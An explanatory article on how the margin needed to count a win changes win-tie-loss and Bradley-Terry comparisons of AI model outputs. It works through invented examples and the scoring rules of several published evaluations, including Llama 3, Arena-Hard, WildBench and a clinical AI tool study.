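# How the margin required for a win changes win-tie-loss comparisons of AI model outputs

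## How is a win-tie-loss ranking built from ratings?

A win-tie-loss comparison is a way to find out which of two AI systems gives better answers. Both systems answer the same prompts (questions or instructions), a person or another AI model judges the answers, and the evaluator records whether the first system won, lost or tied on each prompt. Researchers often use this method when no answer key exists, because a judge can say which of two summaries or medical explanations is better even when it can't mark either one as correct.

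The margin is how much better one answer must be than another to count as a win. Evaluators have to choose it before they can count wins, and their choice can change which system ranks higher. Clinical trial statisticians face the same choice in generalized pairwise comparisons, a method that compares patients two at a time to see which one fared better. They have worked out many of the definitions that AI evaluators now use under other names.

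### Six prompts, two systems

In this invented example, systems A and B answer six prompts, and a judge rates each answer from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). Each step on that scale is called a level.

| Prompt | A's level | B's level | D | Result at m = 1 | Result at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise a news article | 4 | 3 | +1 | A wins | tie |
| 2. Draft a complaint letter | 5 | 4 | +1 | A wins | tie |
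| 3. Explain a tax form | 5 | 3 | +2 | A wins | A wins |
| 4. Translate a recipe | 4 | 4 | 0 | tie | tie |
| 5. Fix a short program | 2 | 4 | −2 | B wins | B wins |
| 6. Check a drug dose | 1 | 4 | −3 | B wins | B wins |

Column D shows the level difference, which is A's level minus B's level on the same prompt. The margin, m, is the smallest level difference that counts as a win. A wins a prompt if D is at least m, B wins if D is −m or lower, and anything in between is a tie. At m = 1 every difference counts, so A leads with three wins, one tie and two losses. At m = 2 A's one-level wins on the article and the letter become ties, so B leads on the same ratings because A now has one win, three ties and two losses.

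Pairing AI outputs is easy because both systems can answer the same prompt. But a patient in a two-arm trial usually gets either the treatment or the control, so statisticians compare every treated patient with every control patient. They score each pair +1, −1 or 0 and average the scores, as *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis* explains.

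Papers differ on whether a difference exactly equal to the margin counts as a win or a tie. Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, give the treatment a win when the difference is at least the margin, and Ozenne, Cantagallo and Verbeeck use the same rule in their statistical software (*BuyseTest package*). *Covariate Adjustment for Time-Restricted Marginal Win Statistics in Randomized Trials* (2026) requires the difference to exceed the margin, so a difference equal to it is a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025), a method for making AI judges more consistent, also treats a pair as tied unless the gap exceeds its tolerance.

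The rules "at least m" and "more than m" rarely disagree for a quantity measured in fine steps, such as survival time in days. They often disagree on whole-number levels, where "more than m" means "at least m + 1". *Composite endpoints, including patient reported outcomes, in rare diseases* gives the example of a patient who wins only with a difference of more than three blisters, which in practice means at least four. In the six-prompt table, an evaluator who announces "a margin of 1" but means "more than 1" gets the counts in the right-hand column, where the lead is reversed, so the margin is ambiguous unless the inequality is stated too.

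The threshold for a win can be unclear even when a paper gives its formula. *ACADATA* (2025), a dataset of academic translations, compares systems by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The text sets a threshold of 5 points, but the formula for a win uses 1 and the formula for the final tally uses 5. The 1 is probably a mistake, but a reader who wants to reproduce the tally has to guess.

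### Where the level difference comes from

In the table, the judge rated each answer separately and the evaluator subtracted one rating from the other. Existing ratings can be converted the same way. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this with SummEval, a collection of human ratings of machine-written summaries. It matched every system against every other, which gave 1,000 pairs of summaries and, with eight raters per pair, 8,000 verdicts. The first system in a pair won 40.39% of the verdicts, the second won 44.92%, and 14.69% were ties.

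D can also come from a single judgment in which the judge compares both answers. The judge picks a phrase from a graded scale, and the evaluator codes it as 0 for "about the same", 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" or 3 for "much better". The number is positive if the phrase favours A and negative if it favours B. With a margin of 2, "slightly better" is no longer enough for a win. Scales differ in how many phrases they offer. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, which were "about the same" and either "slightly better" or "much better" for each answer. On that scale, a win with a margin of 2 requires "much better".

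Some rating scales don't let annotators record a tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators six codes from −3 to 3, excluding 0, and told them to rate the shorter response slightly better if they thought the two were equal. Negative codes favour the first response, so the sign must be flipped to match D. Zeros appear in the dataset only when the average of the three most consistent annotators' codes rounds to 0.

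The same guidelines also link the phrases to the separate helpfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, that annotators gave each response. Annotators were to use "slightly better" for a gap of at most one point, "better" for a gap of one or two, and "much better" for a gap of at least two. Because these ranges overlap, a one-point gap can be coded 1 or 2, and a two-point gap 2 or 3. If one margin of 2 is applied to the phrases and another to subtracted ratings, the two margins will select similar but not identical sets of prompts.

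Answers that tie when rated separately can still have a winner when compared directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the AI model GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100, but it used only about twenty distinct values, and 67% of pairs received identical scores. The researchers then showed it pairs side by side, with a tie allowed. Among the 3,662 pairs that had tied on separate scores although the study's reference standard preferred one answer, GPT-5 now picked a side in 97.9%, with 78.5% accuracy. Most of those ties therefore came from the coarse scale, since GPT-5 could tell the answers apart when it compared them directly.

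*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cautions against generalising from that. Two smaller judge models gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet they still picked winners when comparing the answers side by side, and often picked a different winner when the question was repeated. A side-by-side comparison can detect a real difference that separate scores miss, or it can pick a winner when the answers barely differ. Telling which has happened requires a check against an outside standard, which the GPT-5 study had.

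Another design falls between grading responses separately and comparing them directly. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding AI answers are in 47 languages, the judge prompt includes both responses and instructs the judge to grade each from 1 to 5. The evaluator still subtracts one grade from the other, but the judge can see both responses when grading each one.

### Five ways to summarise the same count

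W, T and L are the numbers of prompts that A wins, ties and loses, and n is their total. Evaluators reduce these counts to a single number in at least five ways.

| Summary | Formula | At m = 1 | At m = 2 | Value when W = L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net win rate, N(m) | (W − L) / n | +16.7% | −16.7% | 0 |
| Half-credit win rate | (W + T/2) / n | 58.3% | 41.7% | 50% |
| Win rate over decisive comparisons | W / (W + L) | 60.0% | 33.3% | 50% |
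| Wins-or-ties rate | (W + T) / n | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% or more |
| Win ratio | W / L | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The net win rate is the share of prompts A wins minus the share it loses. Trial statisticians call it the net benefit, and Li and colleagues explain that a value of 0.08 means eight more wins than losses in every hundred pairs. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) calls the same quantity Net Gain and calculates it from annotators' labels of AI search answers as good, same or bad relative to a baseline.

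The half-credit win rate always equals one half plus half the net win rate, so reporting both adds no information.

A decisive comparison is one that ends in a win or a loss. The win rate over decisive comparisons excludes ties, so it can be high even when most prompts were ties. The win ratio also excludes ties. In addition, it becomes unstable when losses are rare and is undefined when there are none, which is partly why Li and colleagues prefer the net benefit.

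The wins-or-ties rate stays at 66.7% in the table while the verdict changes on every other measure, because raising the margin turned A's narrow wins into ties and this rate gives full credit for both. It can be the right choice when matching the other output counts as a success. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for example, estimates the economic value of AI work and credits the system with a task's full dollar value if a judge rates its output at least as good as a human expert's. But the rate is a poor way to decide which system is better, since two identical systems that always tie would each score 100%.

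The same win-tie-loss count can produce very different figures. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, 2026) compared a revised role-playing chatbot with its predecessor in 600 blinded human judgments and recorded 294 wins, 187 ties and 119 losses for the new system. Its win rate was 49.0% of all comparisons, 64.6% with half credit for ties, or 71.2% with ties excluded, which is the figure in the abstract. The same count gives a net win rate of 29.2%, a wins-or-ties rate of 80.2% and a win ratio of 2.47. All are correct and all favour the new system, but a reader who sees "49%" in one paper and "80%" in another could easily take them for different results.

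Methods in trial statistics also differ in how they treat ties. Some count a tie as a loss, some count it as half a win, and some discard it (Even and Josse, 2026, *Rethinking the Win Ratio*). *ACADATA* combines two of the formulas above by dividing wins minus losses by the number of decisive comparisons.

### From pairs to a ranking

An evaluator comparing more than two systems has a count for each pair and must combine these counts into one ranking. The simplest way is to average each system's results over all its opponents. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, rounds scores to three decimals and then computes the share of contests, across all opponents and tasks, in which each agent scored strictly higher. A tie counts as a win for neither agent.

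*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) averages net win rates instead. Physicians compared answers from four systems on a five-point side-by-side scale. For accuracy, the averages were +24.7% for the specialised tool OpenEvidence, −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. The paper also includes the full grid of head-to-head results, which shows detail lost in the averages. In comparisons between Gemini and Claude, physicians preferred Gemini in 28.5% and Claude in 26.4%, which leaves about 45% as ties.

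Twenty systems make 190 pairs, so it takes fewer comparisons to test each system against one fixed baseline. *GDPval* (2025) uses the work of human professionals as the baseline, and graders from the relevant occupation compare it blind with the AI models' work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so reducing the number saves substantial time. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, measures each model's win rate against one reference model.

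Preferences between models can be circular. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, the ranking depends on which model serves as the baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared 20 models in a full round-robin and checked the resulting ranking against that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. When both methods controlled for answer length, the round-robin agreed with the users' ranking better than AlpacaEval did, by 1.4% on one measure of rank correlation and 4.2% on another. That improvement may be too small to justify a full round-robin for some evaluators.

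The remaining method estimates each system's strength from all the results at once, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The model sets the probability that system i beats system j at exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two systems' strengths. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

Evaluators often rescale the strengths so that a 400-point gap means 10-to-1 odds of winning, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does for a French voting site. Fitted strengths and plain win rates usually rank systems similarly, but they can differ. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese–English translation, compares each new system with 20 fixed anchor systems. It notes that beating a strong anchor raises the fitted score more than beating a weak one, while a win rate counts both wins equally.

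The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so evaluators have to split them or extend the model. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025). *ORAV* (2026), a test of five audio and video generators, uses an extended model and converts each system's strength into an expected win rate against a random opponent. These rates range from 68.4% for the best system to 29.9% for the worst.

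*PerfArena* (2026) applies the whole procedure to measurements instead of ratings. It measures the running time, energy use and memory of programs that different AI models wrote for the same problem. If two values differ by less than the measurement noise, they count as a tie and each model gets half a win. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to these pairwise results, which gives each AI model one strength per measure, and ranks the models by strength. The margin determines which measurements become wins and which become ties. The fit uses only those results, so the ranking depends on the margin just as much as a simple count does.

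### What the count loses

A's average level in the six-prompt table is 3.50 and B's is 3.67, so B is better by average rating, although A wins three prompts to two at m = 1. Once a difference reaches the margin, the count records its direction but not its size, so A's three-level loss on the drug dose counts no more than a one-level win on the complaint letter. *RankJudge* (2026) encountered this loss of information when it tested AI judges on pairs of conversations, one good and one deliberately flawed. One judge scored the good conversation more than four points higher on a ten-point scale, while the three weakest judges put the gap below one point. Converting the scores to a choice of winner removes that difference between the judges.

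On whole-number levels, the average level difference equals the sum of the net win rates at every margin. A difference of three levels meets the margins of 1, 2 and 3, so it is counted three times in the sum. A count at one margin gives only one term of the sum. In the table, N(1) is +1/6, N(2) is −1/6 and N(3) is −1/6, which add up to −1/6, the difference between the averages of 3.50 and 3.67.

There are still decent reasons to prefer the single term. The average assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, which few judges would say with confidence. It also lets one disastrous answer outweigh several small advantages. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that averaged accuracy penalised models with rare but serious errors, while pairwise comparisons still identified these models as strong. Whether that favours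 pairwise comparison depends on the use. Overlooking one bad answer may be helpful when choosing a tool for complaint letters, but not when choosing one that checks drug doses.

In real data, too, the win rate can change while the mean score difference stays near zero. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared fact-checking notes by AI and by people on the same posts on X, using the platform's helpfulness scores. The AI notes won 52.3% of 1,020 pairs, with a mean score difference of only 0.029. Some posts had many pairs, and giving every post equal weight lowered the AI's win rate to 46.4%, while the mean difference stayed near zero, at −0.001. Both confidence intervals for the win rate include 50%, so neither result establishes a winner, though either win rate alone would have suggested one. Reporting both a win rate and a mean difference takes little extra work. *Measuring, Localizing,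 and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, computes a half-credit win rate and a mean rating gap from the same judge calls.

Some evaluators keep part of the information about the size of a win. *Before the Action* (2026) gives a system 1 for "significantly better", 0.75 for plain "better", 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for a plain loss, and 0 for a significant one. If one level counts as "better" and two or more as "significantly better", A scores exactly 50% in the six-prompt table, because this scheme averages the half-credit win rates at m = 1 and m = 2, which were 58.3% and 41.7%. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) instead multiplies each rating update by a weight that grows with the size of the win. The weight is 1 for a win of typical size, 2 at three times the typical size, and capped at 3 from seven times upwards so that one extreme result can't decide the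 ranking.

### Two things called a margin

Papers also use the word "margin" for a system-level gap, the difference between two systems' overall scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its forecasting system's margin over the best rival ranged from 0.5 to 10.7 Bradley–Terry points, depending on the underlying AI model. Feng and colleagues describe their win differences as margins between win and loss rates.

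The margin m applies to each prompt separately, before any overall score is calculated. Raising it turns wins and losses into ties, which changes the counts. An evaluation can also, or instead, set a rule for the system-level gap. For example, it may require a system to lead by five percentage points of net win rate before anyone calls it better. This rule limits what the evaluator may conclude from the total but doesn't change the result for any prompt. In the six-prompt table, the margin can be 2 levels while the system-level gap is 16.7 percentage points in B's favour, and neither number can be calculated from the other.

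## Which margins do published evaluations use?

Evaluators have no standard margin. Some count every stated preference as a win, while others ignore slight preferences, give strong ones extra weight, or cancel a narrow win when the winning answer is much longer. Few explain their choice, and the margin sometimes comes from a rounding rule or a line in the judge's instructions.

### Wins on a graded scale

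Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses a strict margin. Human annotators compared two responses on a seven-point scale, from "much better" for one response through "about the same" to "much better" for the other. Meta counted a win only if the annotator chose "better" or "much better", so "slightly better" had the same effect as "about the same". This is a margin of 2 on a scale coded from −3 to 3. The paper gives no reason for this margin, and its charts leave out ties. Meta published win rates but not the individual ratings, so outsiders can't recompute the result with slight preferences included.

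Feng and colleagues compared clinical AI tools by having physicians rate either answer "much better" or "somewhat better", or call the two "about equal". They counted "somewhat better" as a win, which is a margin of 1 on a scale coded from −2 to 2, and kept ties in the denominator. They gave no reason for this margin, but they tested it by repeating the main analysis with only "much better" as a win.

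The specialised tool OpenEvidence came first and GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria at both margins, although OpenEvidence's net win rate for accuracy fell from +24.7% to +9.6%. The two systems in the middle were less stable:

| Criterion | System | "Somewhat better" wins | Only "much better" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.1% | 0.0% |
| Completeness | Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.8% | +4.6% |
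| Verifiability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.5% | −4.1% |
| Verifiability | Claude Opus 4.8 | −8.6% | +3.3% |

Gemini leads Claude on both criteria at the lower margin and trails it at the higher one. The confidence intervals for all four figures in the last column include zero, so the stricter count is weak evidence that Claude is better. But a reader who saw only one column would conclude that one system was better, and which one would depend on the column.

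The same study treats a one-step difference more leniently when it measures agreement between physicians. It counts two physicians as agreeing if their ratings of the same pair of answers are within one step, and by that definition they agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the criterion. If one physician chose "somewhat better" and another chose "about equal", their ratings would produce a win and a tie but still count as agreement.

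At the main margin, two physicians who produce the same win, tie or loss are always within one step of each other. The published agreement rates are therefore an upper limit on how often physicians produced the same result, and the real figure is lower if any pair split between a win and a tie. Agreement within one step is also easy to reach by chance, since two people choosing at random among the three middle options would reach it 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four criteria and only 0.09 for verifiability.

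If a one-step difference between two physicians is too small to count as disagreement, a one-step preference from one physician also seems too small to decide a comparison. The main margin can still be valid, since many small preferences can add up to a real difference, but the stricter count is worth checking too. Anyone can extend that check because the questions, answers, ratings and analysis code are public.

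### A threshold on an automatic score

*ACADATA* gives conflicting thresholds of 5 and 1 BLEU points and explains neither. Translation researchers have an older 25-point rule, but it is for human ratings, which use a different scale.

One of the paper's headline results depends on the threshold. The researchers trained two translation models further on academic texts and compared each with its original version on a general test set. For the longest quarter of texts translated out of English, the larger model's wins exceeded its losses by 24.9%, and the smaller model's by 21.3%. For translation into English, the figures were 6.4% and 26%.

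Because ties are left out of the denominator, a lead of 24.9% means that the retrained model won about 62 of every 100 decisive comparisons, but it doesn't show how many translations were close enough to count as ties. The abstract describes the result as improving long-context translation "by up to 24.9%", which a reader could mistake for a rise in quality. The larger model gained an average of 1.09 BLEU points over a wider set of 62 language directions. With an average gain that small, raising the threshold from 1 to 5 could exclude a large share of the comparisons.

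The paper reports average scores for each language direction, but a recount needs a score for each text. The retrained models and the test set are public, so a reader could translate the texts again and apply both thresholds.

### Weighted wins and a length condition

Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, counts slight preferences as wins but gives them less weight than strong ones. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), an AI judge compared each model with a fixed baseline on a five-point scale. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, which gave 1,000 judgments per model. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), Arena-Hard credits a model with three wins when the judge strongly prefers its answer, one win when the preference is slight, and half a win when the two answers tie.

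This rule combines two margins. A strong preference meets margins of 1 and 2, while a slight one meets only a margin of 1. Giving strong preferences a weight of three and slight ones a weight of one therefore produces the same net total as adding the net wins at m = 1 to twice the net wins at m = 2. The stated reason for the weights is that penalising large losses more heavily helps to tell models apart. That supports giving strong preferences more weight than slight ones, but it doesn't support choosing three over two or five.

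Yorke instead used evenly spaced weights to compare GPT-4.1 mini with the baseline, o3-mini. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 53 out of 100 with these weights but 48.0% in an earlier run that used Arena-Hard's exact scoring method, so the two scores imply different winners. However, the runs were months apart and Arena-Hard's method also adjusts for writing style, so the weights may explain little of the gap. Readers can separate these effects using Yorke's published raw judge outputs and Arena-Hard's own judgments of other models, which are also available.

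*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users, makes the margin required for a win depend on the lengths of the answers. GPT-4 Turbo judges whether one answer is "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or whether they tie. A model gets +1 for a much better answer, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and the matching negative scores for losses. But a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer. If the judge slightly prefers a 2,000-character answer to a 1,400-character one, the longer answer scores 0 at K = 500 and +0.5 at K = 1,000.

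In effect, an answer more than K characters longer than its rival needs a margin of 2 to win, while the shorter answer still needs a margin of 1. The rule exists because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Unlike most margins in this section, K was chosen by testing: Lin and colleagues tried 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, as well as no penalty, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human judgments.

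The published results for that choice are less decisive. The paper reports correlations only for K = 500 and for no penalty. The table below gives the Pearson correlation between the scores and human ratings from Chatbot Arena, for the top six models and for all 14 models compared.

| Baseline model | Top 6, no penalty | Top 6, K = 500 | All 14, no penalty | All 14, K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
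| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| Average of the three | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.976 |

The penalty helps slightly across all 14 models, but among the top six it helps with one baseline, hurts with another and makes almost no difference otherwise. However, agreement on the models' rank order fell from 0.978 to 0.974 for the average of the three baselines. Differences this small among 14 models are weak evidence of which K is best. Lin and colleagues also chose K using the same kind of human ratings they then used to show how well the benchmark works, which tends to make the chosen value look better than it is.

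Rankings can still change when correlations differ only slightly. The September 2024 leaderboard lists ratings with and without length control but doesn't state K. With length control, Claude 3 Sonnet was just ahead of GPT-4o mini, at 1174.7 to 1173.5. Without it, GPT-4o mini led 1193.2 to 1176.4. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 3,648 characters, compared with 2,670 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Readers who prefer concise answers can set a smaller K on the project's website, and anyone can run the judge again using the public evaluation scripts.

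### Rounding, averaging and instructions to the judge

An evaluation can have a margin without calling it one. *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, for example, rounds scores to three decimals before comparing them. This is sensible because the published scores of rival systems had only three decimals, and extra digits in the new results would have broken ties that the published scores couldn't break.

Unlike a fixed margin, rounding can turn a larger difference into a tie while leaving a smaller one as a win. Scores of 0.9706 and 0.9714 both round to 0.971 and tie. Scores of 0.9714 and 0.9716 round to 0.971 and 0.972, so the second wins, though the difference is a quarter as large. Rounding to three decimals never removes a difference of 0.001 or more, but it may remove a smaller one. Here the effect was minor, with ties in 4 of 168 pairs on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other.

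Because the paper prints the score for every task, anyone can recount the wins with a larger margin. On the second benchmark, BioXArena, each entry has 54 comparisons across nine biomedical tasks. The human reference won 39 comparisons, and the paper's own system, Creative AI Researcher (CAR), won 35. If a win requires a lead of at least 0.01, CAR leads by 26 wins to 25, but the human reference still leads on wins minus losses, by 19 to 16. Requiring a lead of more than 0.01 changes the counts slightly but leaves both rankings the same. The benchmark's organisers have since corrected six of the tasks, so this recount is better evidence of how margins affect results than of how well CAR performs.

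Averaging can also create a margin. Yorke coded each Arena-Hard verdict from −2 to 2, averaged the two answer orders, and counted the prompt as a win for whichever model the average favored. An average of +0.5 was a win, whether it came from a slight preference in one order and a tie in the other, or from a strong preference for one model in one order and a slight preference for its rival in the other. Treating half-point scores as ties would raise the margin from 0.5 to 1. The choice affects many prompts, since 29.5% of scores were half-points. Yorke reports results both ways when measuring how often verdicts change on a rerun.

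The judge's instructions can change the margin before any scores are rounded or averaged. WildBench tells its judge to use the tie option "sparingly". Feng and colleagues, who also tested AI judges, told them to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers". A judge that follows such an instruction will record some near-ties as slight preferences, which a margin of 1 counts as wins. The AI judges in the clinical study reported more extreme net win rates than the physicians did. The instruction may have contributed, but the study didn't test the judges without it.

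### One set of verdicts under three rules

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 prompts, using Meta's seven-point scale. These numbers are invented.

| Verdict | Prompts favouring A | Prompts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 6 | 6 |
| Better | 6 | 18 |
| Slightly better | 30 | 14 |

The other 20 prompts are rated "about the same". A has more wins overall, but most are slight, while B has more wins in the middle category.

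The clinical rule counts every preference, so A wins 42 to 38. The Llama 3 rule counts slight preferences as ties, so B wins 24 to 12, with 64 ties.

Applying Arena-Hard's rule here requires deciding whether "better" counts as a slight or a strong preference, because Arena-Hard's scale has two strengths of preference and this one has three. If "better" counts as slight, A has 54 weighted wins and B has 50. With half credit for the 20 ties, A scores 64 out of 124, or 51.6%. If "better" counts as strong, A has 66 weighted wins and B has 86. A then scores 76 out of 172, or 44.2%, so B leads.

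The clinical study also has a stricter check, which counts only "much better" verdicts. Each system has six, so the result is a draw.

The answers and the judge's opinions stayed the same across these counts. The two Arena-Hard results also show why a margin from one scale can't simply be applied to another. A judge with only two strengths to choose from would have to assign each "better" verdict to one of them, and we can't tell which from the original ratings.

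### The protocols side by side

The last column shows whether readers can recompute the published result at another margin.

| Evaluation | Scale | What counts as a win | Ties | Reason given | Recomputable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | Seven points | "Better" or "much better" | Left out of the charts | None | No, individual ratings are unpublished |
| Feng and colleagues, clinical tools | Five points | "Somewhat better" or "much better" | Stay in the denominator | None, but the paper tests a stricter rule | Yes, ratings and code are public |
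| *ACADATA* | Difference in BLEU | More than 5 points, or 1 in one formula | Dropped from the denominator | None | Only by translating the texts again |
| Li and colleagues, Arena-Hard | Five points | Slight preference is one win, strong is three | Half a win | Penalises large losses more heavily | Yes, judgments are public |
| Lin and colleagues, WildBench | Five points | Slight win scores 0.5, strong scores 1; a slight win becomes a tie if the winner is more than K characters longer | Score 0 | Judges favour long answers; K = 500 fitted human ratings best | K is adjustable online; scripts are public |
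| *Ground, Iterate, Trace* | Task scores to three decimals | Any lead after rounding | A win for neither | Matches the precision of published scores | Yes, the paper prints every task score |

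## Why can a larger margin reverse which system looks better?

Raising the margin turns small differences into ties, while large differences still count as wins or losses. If one system wins often but narrowly, and the other wins less often but by more, the first system leads at a small margin and falls behind at a larger one.

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 400 prompts. A's answer is one level worse than B's on 180 prompts, equal on 100 and two levels better on 120. At m = 1, A has 120 wins and 180 losses, a net win rate of −15%. At m = 2, the 180 losses become ties and A keeps its 120 wins, so its net win rate is +30%. A's average level is 0.15 higher than B's. With 400 prompts, chance alone is unlikely to explain either B's lead at m = 1 or A's lead at m = 2.

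### What a larger margin removes

Write N(m) for A's net win rate at margin m, and P for a share of the prompts. Then

N(m) = P(D ≥ m) − P(D ≤ −m).

On whole-number levels, raising the margin from m to m + 1 affects only the prompts where the two answers differ by exactly m levels. Those wins and losses become ties, so

N(m + 1) − N(m) = P(D = −m) − P(D = m).

Raising the margin from m to m + 1 increases A's net win rate if A has more losses than wins of exactly m levels. In the example, A has 180 one-level losses and no one-level wins, so moving from m = 1 to m = 2 increases its net win rate by 180/400, or 45 percentage points.

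A larger margin can improve A's result without changing which system leads. For B to lead at m = 1 and A at m = 2, A must lead among differences of two levels or more, and B must have a larger lead among one-level differences. Here A leads by 120 prompts among the larger differences, and B leads by 180 among the one-level differences. If A had only 110 one-level losses, it would lead at both margins.

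The trial statisticians Li and colleagues simulated the same pattern. Treatment slightly lowered quality of life for 85% of patients and raised it a lot for the other 15%, so whether treatment looked better or worse overall could depend on the margin required for a win.

A margin turns more comparisons into ties when the systems are closely matched. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight AI judges score pairs of answers from 55 models on six criteria, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the differences. The median difference was about 0.61 points when both models came from the top quarter of a human-voted leaderboard, and about 1.54 when a top-quarter model met a bottom-quarter one. A margin of one point would therefore turn more than half of the comparisons between strong models into ties, but fewer than half of those between strong and weak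 models. This means a margin discards the most comparisons among the leading systems, whose order evaluators usually care about most.

### Adding up the margins

The margin curve plots the net win rate at every margin. When levels are whole numbers, its values add up to the average level difference, as they did for the six prompts earlier. Each row below groups the prompts that share a level difference, and each column shows what they contribute to A's wins minus losses.

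| D | Prompts | At m = 1 | At m = 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 120 | +120 | +120 | +240 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 180 | −180 | 0 | −180 |
| Total | 400 | −60 | +120 | +60 |

Each prompt adds its own D across its row, because it counts once at every margin it meets. Adding the rows and dividing by 400 gives the average of D. Adding the columns and dividing by 400 gives N(1) + N(2) + …, and the grand total is the same either way:

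average of D = N(1) + N(2) + N(3) + …

For the example this is −0.15 + 0.30 = 0.15, since N(3) and everything after it is zero.

A continuous score, such as BLEU, has no steps to count, so an integral replaces the sum:

average of D = ∫ N(t) dt, from t = 0 upwards.

A prompt with a difference of 7.3 points is a win at every margin up to 7.3, so it adds 7.3 to the area under the curve of wins against margin. Yorke's scores move in half-point steps, so the area is half the sum of the wins at margins of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

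Sports forecasters have used the same idea. Ordinary Elo ratings give a team the same credit for winning by one point as by ten. *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* (Moreland and Superdock, 2018) redefines a win as beating the opponent by more than n points and keeps a separate set of ratings for every n. It combines the predictions for all values of n to get the distribution of likely score differences in American football games, and sums over n to get the average difference. Its n works as a handicap against one team, whereas N(m) applies the handicap to each system in turn and subtracts one result from the other.

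The identity lets a reader who has no access to the ratings infer that a reversal exists without knowing which margin produces it. If a paper reports that B won more prompts but A had the higher average, and both figures come from the same ratings, then N(1) is negative and the sum is positive, so at least one larger margin must favour A.

A system can lead both at m = 1, where a win requires a margin of at least one rating level, and on average rating, yet trail at a larger margin. Suppose system A is rated one level higher than system B on 200 prompts, two levels lower on 50 and equal on the other 150. A leads by 37.5 percentage points at m = 1, and its average rating is 0.25 levels higher. At m = 2, A's 200 wins become ties while B's 50 wins still count, so B leads by 12.5 points.

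### Graded weights

Giving large wins more weight might seem to avoid the choice of margin. In fact it replaces one margin with a mixture. Let a one-level win count w₁ and a two-level win count w₂, with losses counting the same amounts against. The net win rate from one-level differences alone is N(1) − N(2), so A's weighted score is

w₁ × [N(1) − N(2)] + w₂ × N(2) = w₁ × N(1) + (w₂ − w₁) × N(2).

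Arena-Hard gives a one-level win a weight of 1 and a two-level win a weight of 3, so A's score in the example is N(1) + 2N(2) = −0.15 + 0.60 = +0.45. Lin and colleagues' WildBench uses weights of 0.5 and 1. Without its length rule, A's score is half of N(1) plus half of N(2), or +0.075. A leads under both. A has 180 small losses and 120 larger wins, so it leads whenever a two-level win counts more than 1.5 times as much as a one-level win. An evaluator who counted a two-level win only 1.25 times as much would put B first.

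Arena-Hard then normalises those totals by dividing by the total weight and giving half credit for ties, which turns +0.45 into a score of 64.1%. In a contest between two systems, normalising can't change which one is ahead, because the score is above 50% exactly when the weighted wins exceed the weighted losses. But it can change the order of several systems compared with the same baseline, because a system with many strong verdicts in both directions has its total divided by a larger weight.

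The weights also matter in real data. For completeness in Feng and colleagues' clinical comparison, the formula gives Gemini and Claude these scores, in percentage points:

| Weight of "somewhat better" | Weight of "much better" | Gemini | Claude | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (same as m = 1) | +3.1 | −3.8 | Gemini |
| 1 | 2 | +3.1 | +0.8 | Gemini |
| 1 | 3 | +3.1 | +5.4 | Claude |
| 0 | 1 (same as m = 2) | 0.0 | +4.6 | Claude |

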